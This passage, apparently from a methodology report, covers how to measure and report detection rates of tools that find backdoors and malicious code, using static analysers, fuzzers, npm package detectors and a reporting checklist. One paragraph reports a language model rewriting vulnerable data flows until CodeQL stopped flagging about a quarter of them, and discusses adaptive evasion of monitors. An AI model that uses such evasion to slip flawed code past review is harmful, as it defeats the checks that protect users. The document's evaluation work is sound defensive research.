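If the two groups' errors had been independent, about 44 bugs would have been missed by both groups, so the two approaches complemented each other slightly better than chance. However, in the table, a static analyser counts as finding a bug if it gave a similar kind of warning anywhere in the right function. Two researchers read the warnings and found that the analysers had identified only 12 bugs closely enough for a code reviewer to recognise them. On that stricter count, at least 57 of the 112 bugs,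 or just over half, were missed by both approaches.

The ROSARUM results from Kokkonis and colleagues allow a similar comparison for deliberate backdoors. The four backdoors that STRINGER found by searching for fixed strings account for 10 of the 24 fuzzing runs that failed. Using both methods would leave 14 failures in 180 runs, compared with about 19 if the two methods' errors were independent. Thirteen of the 14 involve the Belkin router program, so a different choice of programs could change the result a lot.

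A tester should say whether a percentage measures successful runs, backdoors found in every run, or backdoors found at least once. Fuzzing with the ROSA tool succeeded in 87% of runs, found 11 of the 17 backdoors in every run, and found all 17 at least once if the Belkin runs with specialised seeds are included. Someone who can do only one run should expect the 87% success rate. Ten runs on one program are not ten independent samples, so a confidence interval that treats all 180 runs as independent would be too narrow.

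Each new stage brings its own false alarms. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* paired GuardDog with Packj, a tool that flags any package using certain sensitive functions. Packj caught most of the 647 malicious packages that GuardDog missed, but it added about 6,000 false alarms, and the share of correct flags fell from 97% to about 50%. When both GuardDog and IntelGuard, a language-model detector, had to flag a package, over 99% of flags were correct, but the detection rate was 86%, lower than either tool's rate alone.

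To measure how well two detectors complement each other, the same study uses McNemar's statistic, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of packages that only the first or only the second got right. This is a poor measure of complementarity because two detectors that each catch 100 malicious packages the other misses would score zero, even though using both would catch 100 more than using either alone. Publishing the four counts, as in the tables above, avoids the problem.

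### Why rates from different collections do not average

Source checks caught 70% of the vote counters, STRINGER caught 24% of the ROSARUM backdoors, and GuardDog caught 90% of the malicious npm packages. The average is 61%, but no tool had that rate on any collection. Pooling the samples doesn't help either, because the npm set has 6,420 malicious packages and adding 40 vote counters barely changes GuardDog's 90%.

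The three figures measure different things. Many of the vote counters are disguised to fool human readers, while ROSARUM's backdoors are hidden mainly by the size of the programs around them. The npm packages mostly steal data or run commands openly, and 80% use no evasion technique. What counts as a catch also varies, from a compiler warning on the exact line to a verdict on a whole package.

Even within one collection, the overall detection rate depends on the mix of attack types. GuardDog detected over 94% of the npm packages that steal data, but only 7% of those that build and run new code while the program is running. A collection with a larger share of the second kind would have given a lower overall rate for the same tool.

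Shared benchmarks would make comparisons easier, but they are rare. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analysers, found that developers had evaluated nearly all of them on custom benchmarks. More than half of the papers did not systematically report the analyser's limitations. Kokkonis and colleagues found that earlier researchers had each used a different small collection of backdoors. Until shared benchmarks are more common, it is safest to list the results for each collection separately.

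### When the authors of the code can adapt

A detection rate measures how well a monitor did against code that people had already written, and it can fall even if the monitor stays the same. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, a decision tree that classifies packages by simple statistics detected 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Malicious packages had become simpler, so they looked more like benign ones. The results contain no evidence that the attackers were trying to evade this detector.

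An author who can run the monitor has a bigger advantage. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote vulnerable data flows, with three tries at each, and CodeQL no longer flagged 26% of them. A tester can measure this advantage by giving some authors access to the monitor and a fixed number of attempts, then reporting the detection rate after each attempt. The rewritten samples must still misbehave, or harmless programs that the monitor passes will be counted as misses. If the monitor's developers respond with new rules, the tester also has to remeasure the false-alarm rate on honest programs.

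### A reporting checklist

A reader needs the following details to interpret a detection rate. The right-hand column fills them in for the vote counters:

| What to report | The 40 vote counters |
|---|---|
| Where the samples came from, and who selected them | Entries that the contest's judges scored, minus one with no attack |
| Whether each sample misbehaves when run, and on which input or date | Nine need election day; Davis's entry counted correctly in Wheeler's environment |
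| How many distinct tricks the samples use | Five common kinds cover 25 entries; the other 15 vary |
| What the monitor received | Source code and the compile command |
| Tool versions and settings | gcc 7.5.0 with two bundles of warnings and seven other options |
| What counted as a catch | A warning or rule that points to the attack itself |
| Which results came from running a tool | gcc's 15 catches; the other 13 source catches are judgements |
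| Detection rate, with counts and an interval | 28 of 40, or 55% to 82% |
| False-alarm rate, and the number of honest programs behind it | Not measured |
| Expected share of backdoored programs in use | Not stated, so nobody can calculate how many flags would be correct |
| Scores of trivial detectors, in case a learned detector relies on a shortcut such as program length | Not applicable, as none of the checks was learned |
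| Test inputs, running time and number of runs | None, as the test results are judgements too |
| How many samples each combination of stages missed | Source checks alone 9, ordinary tests alone 6, both 3 |
| Whether the tester fixed the checks before seeing the samples | No, although the gcc warnings already existed |
| Whether the authors could try their code against the monitor | No, because that version of gcc came out years later |
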